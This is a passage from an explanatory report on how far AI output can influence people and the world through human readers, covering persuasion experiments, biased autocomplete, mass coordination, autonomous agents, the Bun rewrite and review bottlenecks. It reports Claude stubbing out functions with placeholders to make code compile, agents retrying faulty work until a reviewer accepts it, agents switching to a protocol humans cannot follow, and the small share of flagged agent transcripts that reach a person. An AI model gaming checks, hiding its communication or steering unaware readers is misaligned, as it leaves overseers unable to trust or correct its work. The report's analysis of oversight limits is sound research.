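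Most of the effect on opinions wore off. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Keeping an opinion in place would probably take repeated conversations, and so more attention time, though it is still unknown whether repetition would sustain the effect. The participants were also paid, and both Hackenburg studies warn that few people may choose to spend so long discussing politics with an AI.

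### Why percentage points are not bits

These changes of opinion can't be converted into bits, because a shift of 14 points is an average. Everyone may have moved by 14 points, or one person in seven may have moved by 98 while the others didn't move at all.

A deeper problem is that bits count alternatives, and the AI argued for only one position on each issue. The researchers randomly assigned people to a persuasive conversation or a control group, so one could calculate the mutual information between a person's group and their final rating. But if a coin toss decides the group, the mutual information can't exceed 1 bit, whether the AI makes three claims or 300. It would measure how well someone could guess a participant's group from their rating, not how much of the text had affected them.

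To measure how precisely an AI can steer opinions, researchers would have to give it many different targets on the same issue, such as bringing some readers to a rating of 20, others to 40 and others to 90. They could then calculate from the final ratings how many bits of information readers' opinions carry about the targets. The face experiment allowed this kind of calculation because the AI's verdict took one of two values and people's responses to each were known.

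### When more advice is less welcome

More text does not always bring more influence, because evaluating advice takes effort. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI sometimes withholds advice. The study analysed 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other received no advice on two of the middle four, and the instructions had explained that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

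The 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly accepted 38.2 percent of the advice when it was constant and 53.3 percent when it came with gaps. They accepted less of the constant advice as the experiment went on, even though all the advice was sound. Everyone else accepted 73.4 percent with constant advice and 68.1 percent with gaps, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

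The self-rated experts also found the task less of a burden when the AI sometimes gave no advice, rating the burden 2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 when it always gave advice. People who reported a heavier burden were less likely to accept advice. This is modest support for the idea that the effort of processing advice makes people less likely to accept it. The researchers estimated that the lighter burden raised acceptance among self-rated experts by only about 2.3 percentage points, compared with the 15-point difference between the groups. They also measured burden after the decisions, so people who had rejected the advice may have remembered it as more tiresome than it was.

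Also, where one group received no advice, the other was advised to choose a particular good option, even if the person had already chosen an equally good one. That could be irritating, but the researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement accepted less advice later.

The experiment took about 15 minutes and did not measure reading rates, so it shows how willing people are to use advice, not how much they can absorb. Its result is compatible with the persuasion experiments if additional information takes knowledgeable readers more effort to process because they have to reconcile it with their own views. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 for those who knew less). Overload might also make readers easier to steer. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence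 Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) proposes, without new data, that overload makes people passive and that they stop evaluating what they read.

### Suggestions that writers do not notice

Writing assistants can influence people with much less text than a persuasive conversation uses. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant biased for or against social media. Compared with people who wrote without AI, they were twice as likely to take the assistant's side in their paragraph, and in a later survey they also shared its opinion significantly more often.

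*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. *Science Advances* published it in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. As people wrote about a public issue, an AI assistant suggested biased completions of their sentences. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). In a survey afterwards, people's opinions had moved towards the AI's position, and most had not noticed the bias.

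Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that biased autocomplete shifted people's opinions by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even when they did not accept the suggested text. An answer on a five-point scale contains at most 2.3 bits, so an effect of this size fits easily within the reader's limit.

The form of the text seems to matter as well as the amount. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased AI writing suggestions changed people's opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and that warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the change. The researchers attribute this to people partly writing the biased view themselves, which is known to affect what they believe.

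*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an opinionated assistant evaluate and elaborate on its ideas instead of searching their own memory for ideas. This is another form of selection, because the AI's suggestions determine which ideas the writer considers first. Accepting or rejecting each suggestion is only a one-bit choice, but the writer may never think of a view that the AI doesn't suggest.

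People also approve AI text that misrepresents them. In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then wrote its own version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the person could edit that version until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23 percent of the AI's paragraphs and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63 percent of cases.

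Other people then read both versions without knowing which was which. The AI-assisted paragraphs made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they did not want to seem more extreme. In a follow-up experiment, explicit warnings about such distortions had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred it. A writer who passes on a whole paragraph unedited has made only one decision about it. But this doesn't show that the writers' own opinions had changed, because they may have accepted the distortion in exchange for clearer prose.

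## What changes when many people read AI advice at once?

An AI that advises many people can affect the world with more information than one that advises a single person, because each reader has a separate limit. If *N* people each read for *T* seconds at *C* bits per second, together they can take in at most *N* × *C* × *T* bits. Let *M* now stand for everything the AI writes to all of them, and *R*₁ to *R*<sub>N</sub> for what each of them then does. The two ceilings for a single reader become

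$$I(M;R_1,\dots,R_N)\le \min\big(H(M),\;N\,C\,T\big)$$

The readers can't raise the second ceiling by talking to each other. They can pass on what they have read, but information from the AI enters the group only when someone reads it.

The Russian news report ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) gives OpenAI's September count of weekly ChatGPT users as 1.2 billion. Assume, purely for illustration, that each of them reads ChatGPT's answers for one minute a week. At ten bits per second, their combined limit is

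$$1.2\times10^{9} \times 60\ \text{s} \times 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}} = 7.2\times10^{11}\ \text{bits}$$

or 90 gigabytes. By Zheng and Meister's calculation for a lifetime, 23 people would need 100 years to absorb that much. At 40 bits per second, the combined limit is about 2.9 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits.

### What people ask, and how much they read

One minute a week is probably too low. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, report that in July 2025 about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If we also assume that each answer had 200 words and that people read every word at an average pace, they would spend about 22 minutes a week reading. For 1.2 billion users, the combined limit is then 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits a week at ten bits per second. The true figure depends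 on how much people skim, which message counts don't measure.

People also seem to spend more time with the system as they get used to it. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50 percent more messages per day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

About half of the messages come close to asking for advice. Chatterji and colleagues classify 49 percent as "asking", meaning the user wants information or clarification to inform a decision. Another 40 percent are "doing", where the user wants a finished product such as an email, and 11 percent express feelings or views. At 26 messages a week, the average user asks for information about 13 times. The most common topic is practical guidance, such as tutoring or a workout plan. According to a United Nations University summary of the study, practical guidance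 has a share of about 29 percent, and information-seeking grew from 14 to 24 percent.

Some of this advice concerns serious matters, such as health. Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026) cites an OpenAI report in which health care accounts for more than 5 percent of all messages. People ask about symptoms, treatments, bills and insurance.

The 2025 study used language models to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, so that no person had to read them. It covered only consumer accounts, and six of its seven authors worked at OpenAI. Newer OpenAI data show a similar pattern. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are still the leading uses, and asking is still the largest category outside work. People are more than twice as likely to want a finished product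 at work as elsewhere. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, leaves out company accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably underrepresents business and technical use. None of these figures measure how often people follow the advice.

### The same message for everyone

If an AI sends the same 1,000-word text to all 1.2 billion users, the copies together contain no more information than one copy, about 5,000 bits, because anyone who has read one can predict the others perfectly. The limit is therefore the text's 5,000 bits, since the readers' combined limit of 7.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits is more than a hundred million times larger.

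The extra copies do make up for readers who ignore the advice. When a patient follows the AI half the time, their choice carries only about 0.45 bits of information about its recommendation. But among 100 such patients, about 62 would get the recommended treatment and 12 or 13 would get each of the other three, so anyone who counted could tell which one the AI recommended. Together, their choices carry almost the full 2 bits.

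The same advice can have a large total effect when many people read it, even if it barely influences each reader. Suppose a million people face a yes-or-no question and each is equally likely to choose either answer. The number who choose "yes" will typically vary by about 500 from chance alone. If the AI's advice raises everyone's probability of choosing "yes" from 50 to 51 percent, about 10,000 more people will choose it, which is twenty times the chance variation and could decide a close referendum. Yet the effect would be too small to notice in any one reader. If the AI was equally likely to push towards "yes" or "no", each person's answer would give only about 0.0003 bits of information about which way it pushed.

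When people consult many different advisers, some of the errors cancel out, but an error in a common source pushes everyone in the same direction. Sound advice can also fail when too many people follow it. For example, if an assistant sends every driver down the same quiet side street to avoid a traffic jam, that street can become congested too.

Chatbots rarely send different users identical text. Chatterji and colleagues distinguish factual questions, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, from requests for guidance that depends on the user, such as a training plan. Everyone should get the same facts but a different training plan. Yet the plans all come from one model and may share its tendencies, such as a preference for certain exercises or a certain degree of caution. Users would then receive a common message in many different wordings.

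### Words that spread from ChatGPT into speech

Word choice is one such habit, and researchers can measure its spread. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues examined whether people had begun to use words in conversation that ChatGPT uses especially often. The result that Xie and Alanwar cite comes from this study, which the researchers have since extended with podcasts up to April 2026. They chose speech because a writer can paste in a word without adopting it, which is hardly possible in unscripted talk.

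To identify the favourite words, the researchers had several GPT models polish texts written by people, including scientific abstracts, emails and school essays. They compared how often each word appeared before and after, and "delve" came at or near the top. They also transcribed podcasts and kept 824,634 episodes (737,083 hours) that contained real dialogue and that a trained classifier judged spontaneous.

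Simply comparing word frequencies before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would confuse its influence with other changes in the language. The researchers therefore built a "synthetic control" for each word by combining words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted to match the word's frequency before the release. The combination's frequency after the release estimates how often the word would have been used without ChatGPT.

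Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcasts containing "delve" was about 44 percent above its control, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 22 to 63. The increase was 32 percent in education podcasts and 31 percent in business podcasts. The word became slightly less common in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most strongly, 28 became more common and eight became less common. The change was clearly larger than chance would explain for 13 of the words that rose and two of those that fell. The researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier start dates, whose follow-up periods ended before ChatGPT existed, and found no such increase.

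To test whether chatting alone could have this effect, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with an AI that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no AI present. They used the AI's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 had noticed the AI's choice of words.

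Because the synonym each person saw was random, the experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can change word choice, at least for a few minutes. The causal claim about podcasts is weaker. The recordings don't show who had used ChatGPT, and a host could have picked up "delve" from a guest or from an article written with AI. ChatGPT may also have changed how often people say the words in the control mixture. The podcasts are all in English, and people who appear on them are not typical speakers. Still, the timing of the effect and its concentration in words ChatGPT uses especially often are hard to explain if ChatGPT played no part.

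A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a similar shift but did not establish its cause. It covered 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Use of twenty AI-associated words rose by about 23 percent on average, while use of their synonyms hardly changed. The change varied widely from word to word, and "crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer.

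Changes in word use are tiny for any one speaker. In the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied, "delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, an increase too small to be statistically significant in their sample. At 160 words per minute, that is one extra "delve" in about 76 hours of talk. Researchers can detect such shifts only because many speakers change in the same direction.

The rise of "delve" didn't last, either. Yakura and colleagues found that its use peaked around mid-2024, then fell below the control by 15 percent in science and technology podcasts and 30 percent in business podcasts. By then, the press and social media had made it famous as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" received less attention and remained more common than before. People may resist a shared influence once they can recognise it.

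### A different message for each reader

An AI that writes something different to each person can use much more of the combined limit, and its influence might leave no common pattern for researchers to find. In principle, it could tell each of its 1.2 billion users whom to meet, on which day and where. At 97 bits per person, this would use a sixth of their combined limit for one minute of reading.

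The number of readers matters most for coordination. Suppose 10,000 drivers are leaving a stadium by eight roads, and an AI assigns each driver a road to prevent a jam. Each assignment contains 3 bits, so the whole plan contains 30,000. A single organiser reading ten bits per second would need 50 minutes to read the plan, and most of the drivers would have left by then. If each driver reads only their own assignment at the same speed, it takes them 0.3 seconds.

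People can sometimes coordinate through a common message too. "Take the road nearest your seat" is the same message for everyone, but it sends drivers to different roads because each driver knows where they are sitting. This doesn't work if the plan depends on something that only the AI knows, such as how many drivers are heading for each suburb.

Tailored messages also require the AI to know enough about each reader to give a useful instruction. The AI would have to share information between conversations, or every copy would have to follow a plan fixed in advance. Readers would have to see their instructions in time, and those who open the app only once a week might not.

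The readers would also have to comply. If each person independently follows an instruction 90 percent of the time, the chance that ten people all do so is 35 percent, and for 100 people it is about 1 in 38,000. The stadium plan would still work if a tenth of the drivers ignored it, but a plan in which every step is essential would almost certainly fail. An AI could correct for refusals if people told it what they had done, but the corrections would take more of their attention. No experiment seems to have tested whether an AI can coordinate large numbers of readers who don't know that they are part of a plan.

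### Other sources and disagreement

People also listen to doctors, relatives and the news, which often contradict an AI. Each contradiction makes a reader less likely to follow the advice, which weakens any plan that depends on many people following it at once. Readers can discover tailored messages by comparing the advice they received. Two neighbours have grounds for suspicion if their assistants gave them incompatible reasons for the same decision. If both received the same advice, they may find this reassuring, although it is hardly independent evidence.

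A second chatbot offers some protection. According to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, Google's Gemini app has a billion monthly users, and Meta claimed more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025. Those monthly counts can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's weekly ones, but OpenAI claimed, when ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, that people spent four times as long with it as with all other AI apps combined. If so, OpenAI's models received about four fifths of the time people spent on AI apps. Different companies' models may also resemble one another. Xie and Alanwar cite research in which training models to suit people's preferences narrowed the range of concepts the models expressed, and no model was as diverse as a human population.

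Friends and relatives are not fully independent sources if they have consulted the same AI. Yakura and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated social network in which agents copy one another's choice of word, except for one agent that never changes its own. When that agent had many connections, its word spread much further than when it was an ordinary member, and reached agents that had no direct contact with it. The simulation only demonstrates a mechanism, but it implies that an AI can influence people who never read its answers, as long as they talk to people who do.

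## Where does automation remove the reader's limit?

Automation removes the reader's limit wherever a machine carries out AI output that nobody has read, because the limit applies only when the output has to go through a reader to affect the world. A route that bypasses the reader is a **direct path**. For example, someone might run a program without looking at it, or an AI agent (a system that takes actions itself, such as editing files or sending messages) might pay a bill. On a direct path, the AI's influence can be as large as the information in its output and can take effect as fast as the machines can work.

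In the search for the lost hiker, a person entering the drones' headings by hand could pass on only one in 60. If software sends the AI's headings straight to the drones, every heading gets through. A network link of 100 million bits per second could carry the headings of 33 million drones. Likewise, pasting a 10,000-bit program takes a few seconds, compared with 17 minutes to copy it out by hand.

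On a direct path, the slowest remaining step sets the pace, which might be the model's writing, a motor's movement, or a legal waiting period. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic saying that even an AI that designs its own successors could not quickly learn what a drug does over decades of use, or hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates.

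### From advice to standing permission

Suppose the manager of a dental clinic wants fewer of her 2,000 patients to miss their appointments. She asks an AI how to word a reminder, reads the answer, and writes 50 words herself. At five bits per word, her reminder contains about 250 bits. She chooses them all at her own typing speed. The reader's limit applies in full because the AI can influence her choices only through the advice she has read.

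The next month she asks for a finished letter and sends it to all the patients without reading it. Apart from her request, she contributes one bit, the decision to send it. The 300-word letter contains about 1,500 bits, and on her side only its length limits the AI's influence. But the patients still have to read the letter, and each has a reader's limit, so sending text unread moves the human limit from the sender to the recipients. People already come close to this, as did the writers who left most of the AI's paragraphs unedited in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

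A computer can run code that no human has read. Suppose the AI writes a 200-line program that merges duplicate patient records, and the manager runs it without looking at it. At 30 characters per line and one bit per character (a rough guess, since code differs from prose), the program contains 6,000 bits. The manager again contributes her request and one bit, the decision to run it. Reading the program at 20 characters per second would take her five minutes, while the computer might run it in a second.

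A computer also acts on far more of the text than a person does. Different wording would not have changed how the woman descaled her kettle, but a computer follows each instruction exactly as written, and one wrong character can make it delete the wrong records. But not all 6,000 bits affect the outcome, because computers ignore comments and two differently written programs can do the same thing.

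People ran software without reading its code long before AI could write any. But programmers had chosen every line, so human speed limited how fast software could be written. When an AI writes the code and people run it without reading it, human speed limits neither how fast the code is written nor how soon it is used.

With standing permission, the manager agrees to the output before it exists. She gives an agent 100 words of instructions, or about 500 bits, and lets it run the appointment book without asking her. If it handles 100 requests a day and picks one of 1,024 free slots for each, its choices contain 1,000 bits a day, or 365,000 a year. Patients determine some of these bits by saying when they are free, the manager's instructions determine others, and the agent determines the rest. She could look through its decisions, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh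 and Passi, 2026) points out that agents act and produce output faster than their users can meaningfully review.

*Leverage Laws* (Loosmore, 2026) treats every task as requiring a certain amount of information from the person, who can supply it in the initial instructions, in answers to the agent's questions, or in corrections to the result. Vague instructions save time at first, but the person then has to supply the missing information later, which often takes longer. Loosmore estimates that a person can tell an agent at most about 20 bits per second, roughly the rate of speech. An agent that remembers earlier tasks needs less information, but the person must still supply whatever is new about the current one.

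That minimum applies to a single task. If the same task recurs, the person gives the instructions once, so the effort per repetition shrinks towards zero. The manager's 500 bits cover 36,500 requests in the first year, or about 0.014 bits per request. She has to add more only when circumstances change, such as when the clinic hires another dentist. Loosmore's framework is theoretical, and nobody has measured how much new information typical tasks require.

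The framework also assumes that the task succeeds, but an agent can act on too little information. If the manager never mentions that schoolchildren should get the late-afternoon slots, the agent will still give those slots to someone, and its training or chance will supply the bits she left out. When people contribute fewer bits, more of the outcome depends on what the AI does by default.

### Agents that instruct one another

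The manager could go further and give a group of agents the goal "halve missed appointments by June", which contains 33 bits at one bit per character. One agent might phone the patients, another might rewrite the booking software, and a third might negotiate with agents that work for insurance companies. Most of their instructions would come from other agents, and Loosmore notes that no human bottleneck limits those exchanges.

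The volume can be large. If 50 agents each sent one message a minute, they would exchange 72,000 messages a day.

Agents often write to each other in English, which a person with enough time could read afterwards, but they don't have to. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents began talking in English. After a few sentences, each confirmed that the other was also an AI, and they switched to a modem-like sound protocol that no human listener could follow. Xie and Alanwar consider the switch reasonable because human language suits listeners who take in information slowly, and machines don't share that limit.

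The demonstration came from a hackathon, so it shows that agents can abandon readable language, but not that they usually do. Sound is also a poor medium for machines, which can send each other whole files over a network. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge one advantage of human language, which is that people can inspect it. They describe the loss of auditability as a tradeoff of AI systems that no longer rely on language internally, and the same tradeoff would apply to messages between agents.

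Direct communication makes coordination much easier. In the stadium example, each of 10,000 drivers had to read and follow an assignment. Self-driving cars could receive all 10,000 assignments at once, and a plan that required constant updates would become practical. But Mitchell and colleagues note that groups of agents can still fail because one agent doesn't pass on information that another needs, or doesn't ask for information it lacks.

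### A million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a detailed example of work on a direct path. It describes how Jarred Sumner converted Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner reports that Bun had recurring memory errors. Zig leaves programmers to release memory by hand, whereas Rust handles much of this automatically and rejects many mistakes before the program can run. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to convert it, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features.

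He did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial with three files, he set copies of Claude to work on all 1,448. At peak, about 64 copies ran at once, some writing code and others reviewing it. Together they wrote up to 1,300 lines per minute. At 30 characters per line, that is 650 characters per second, more than 30 times as fast as an average adult reads.

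The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation itself took about two days. None of the code worked at that stage, and the copies of Claude spent most of the remaining time fixing it.

Assuming 30 characters per line and 20 characters per second, reading as many lines as the original contained would take

$$\frac{535{,}496\ \text{lines}\times 30\ \text{characters per line}}{20\ \text{characters per second}} \approx 803{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 223\ \text{hours}$$

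or about 28 eight-hour days. This is an optimistic estimate, because it assumes that people can read code as fast as ordinary non-fiction. The change that Sumner finally accepted was also much longer than the original, and Claude had produced far more text along the way, including drafts and reviews. The table assumes four characters per token for that text.

| Material | Characters | Eight-hour days of reading |
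|---|---|---|
| Original program (535,496 lines) | 16 million | 28 |
| Lines added in the accepted change (1,009,272) | 30 million | 53 |
| Everything Claude wrote (690 million tokens) | 2.8 billion | 4,800 |

If Sumner had read for 16 hours on each of the 11 days, he would have covered about two fifths of the accepted change. He would have needed 13 years of daily reading to get through everything Claude wrote.

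Sumner relied mainly on automatic checks instead. Bun had a large test suite written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the old and the new version. On one version of Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million comparisons between expected and actual results. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that the new version passed the whole suite on all six combinations of operating system and processor before he accepted it.

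The Rust compiler, which translates the code into a form a computer can run, was another check. It initially reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner divided among the copies of Claude.

Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the changes, not the reasoning of the copy that had written them, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they noticed that code the compiler had accepted would release the same memory twice.

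Sumner also read a good deal himself. He checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, compared many passages of Zig and Rust side by side, and watched for signs that the process was going wrong. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some functions with empty placeholders. It also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both problems stopped within a few hours. His rule was about 100 characters long, or roughly 100 bits, and it changed how dozens of agents worked.

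### What the engineer contributed

If Sumner had talked without pause through the three-hour discussion, he could have supplied at most 216,000 bits at Loosmore's 20 bits per second. Even if he had spent every waking second of the 11 days on the project, he could have supplied only 6.3 million bits at ten bits per second. The accepted change contains about 30 million characters, or 30 million bits at one bit per character, so he could not have selected it line by line.

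People, rather than Claude, made most of the choices behind the other 24 million bits when they wrote the original program and its tests over the previous five years. Sumner wanted a mechanical translation that kept the original's structure, and he notes that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the Rust. Someone with the old code and the translation guide could predict most of the new code, so it contains far fewer bits for them.

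A translation like Bun's gives an AI unusually little room to make its own choices, even when nobody reads most of the result, because the older version and the test suite constrain what it writes. A request for a new program leaves more room. If someone asks for "an app that manages my clinic" and runs whatever comes back, the request contains about 30 bits, and the AI decides the rest.

Some unintended changes still got through. Sumner lists 19 known cases in which something that had worked before stopped working, and has since fixed them all. In one, Claude put in a placeholder of 64 where the original used 2,048, and never replaced it. This cut the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects. In another, the Zig code performed a necessary step inside a check. Rust removes the corresponding kind of check from the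 released version of a program, so the step was lost there, though it still ran in the version that developers use for testing.

Nobody knows how many such errors remain. Since the change, Claude has carried out 11 rounds of security review. An automatic tool has also run Bun's file-parsing code 100 billion times with varied inputs, which has led to about 15 proposed fixes that people then review. By Sumner's count, the Rust version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version, so users may well be better off.

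Sumner has an interest in the outcome because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. His account agrees with outside evidence, at least on whether the code is in use. The programmer Simon Willison searched Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for the names of Rust source files and found 563. He concluded that the new version of Bun was running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026).

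Loosmore's measure divides the hours of human work that an agent replaces by the hours people spend on the agent. Sumner estimated that the project would have taken three engineers a year, which is 6,000 hours if each works 2,000. He had at most 176 waking hours in 11 days, so the ratio is at least 34 if his estimate is right.

### The scale of unread work

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell AI tools and have reason to emphasise how much their own staff use them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026. Alphabet gave a figure of 50 percent for new code at Google in 2026. These percentages don't show how much of the code an engineer read before using it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* has a higher figure in its headline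 and adds that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which suggests that engineers there still read a substantial amount of the code.

Businesses also use Claude in ways that may involve no reader. They often connect it to their own software through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025), 77 percent of companies' use of Claude through the API followed automation patterns, and companies often delegated the whole task. Anthropic's Economic Index of January 2026 found that automation still dominated API traffic, whereas just over half of conversations on the chat website were collaborative. But someone may still read the result of a delegated task, so these shares are only a rough guide to how much output takes effect unread.

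Agents are concentrated in software engineering. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the field accounted for nearly half of all agent actions through the public API in Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions. The same analysis found that new users of Claude Code approved all its actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. People seem to grant automatic approval more readily as they get used to the tool, although those who trust it most may just be the ones who keep using it.

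These users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, according to Anthropic. Someone who spent all 20 hours reading code would get through about 48,000 lines. The agents working on Bun could write that many in 37 minutes at their fastest.

The largest published deployment is Anthropic's own. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports figures the company released in September 2026. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any given time in August. Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work Anthropic measured.

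Even so, people can't be reading most of what these agents write. If all 64 agents working on Bun ran the whole time, each wrote an average of about 11 tokens, or 45 characters, per second. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents write at the same pace, about 68,000 people would have to read around the clock to keep up.

Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August. A person who spent one second on each, eight hours a day, would need 95 years to review them. An automatic monitor screens the actions before they take effect, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

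## Can human approval or a deliberately narrow channel restore the limit?

Human approval doesn't restore the reader's limit, because a machine carries out everything the person approves, including any parts they didn't read. A deliberately narrow channel restores a limit, even on a direct path, but makes the AI less useful.

### What an approval lets through

An **approval step** is a point at which a person accepts or rejects AI output before a machine carries it out. The manager of the dental clinic might, for example, have to click "accept" before the computer runs the AI's 200-line program. Her decision carries at most 1 bit, or 0.47 bits on average if she accepts nine programs out of ten, but if she accepts, the computer runs all 6,000 bits of the program.

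She can read the program first, of course. In one minute, at 20 bits per second, she takes in 1,200 bits, and she can reject the program if anything in them looks wrong. The other 4,800 bits get no check from her. If *M* is the program and *R* is what she has taken in by the time she decides, the reader's limit implies

$$H(M\mid R)\;\ge\; H(M)-C\,T$$

When a person approves an AI's output, the parts they haven't read take effect along with the rest. If the output were only advice, those unread parts would have no effect on the world.

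Even a strict reviewer removes few bits from the AI's choice. If the AI could write any of 2<sup>6000</sup> programs and the manager would reject all but one in a million, it could still choose among about 2<sup>5980</sup>, a loss of only 20 bits. Those 20 bits may be the important ones, for instance if she rejects every program that deletes records. But to do that, she has to find the line that does the deleting.

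An agent can also try again after a rejection. If a reviewer mistakenly accepts 5 percent of faulty programs, an agent that keeps submitting new faulty versions has a better than even chance of getting one accepted within 14 attempts.

Human approval is still useful because a well-timed refusal can prevent irreversible damage. The manager doesn't need to understand a program to refuse to run it during opening hours, or before someone has backed up the records.

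### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests (proposed code changes that are accepted into the product) per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

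| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

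He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in code quality, but they are weak evidence about the quality of review. The merge rate would also be high if reviewers accepted everything unread. The share of reversals can fall just because the number of pull requests grows, and each developer made 1.4 times as many reversals but 1.8 times as many pull requests. Reversals also don't capture faults that nobody has noticed yet. If quality did hold up, the automated reviewers may be the reason.

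Reading speed alone can't explain why people reviewed less. The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month before the target and 12,505 in April 2026. At the reading speed assumed for Bun's code, a colleague could read a month of those changes in about two hours before the target and five hours in April 2026. Understanding the changes takes much longer, because a reviewer has to know what the surrounding code does and imagine how each change could go wrong.

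Changes that received written comments also took longer to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first draft to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster.

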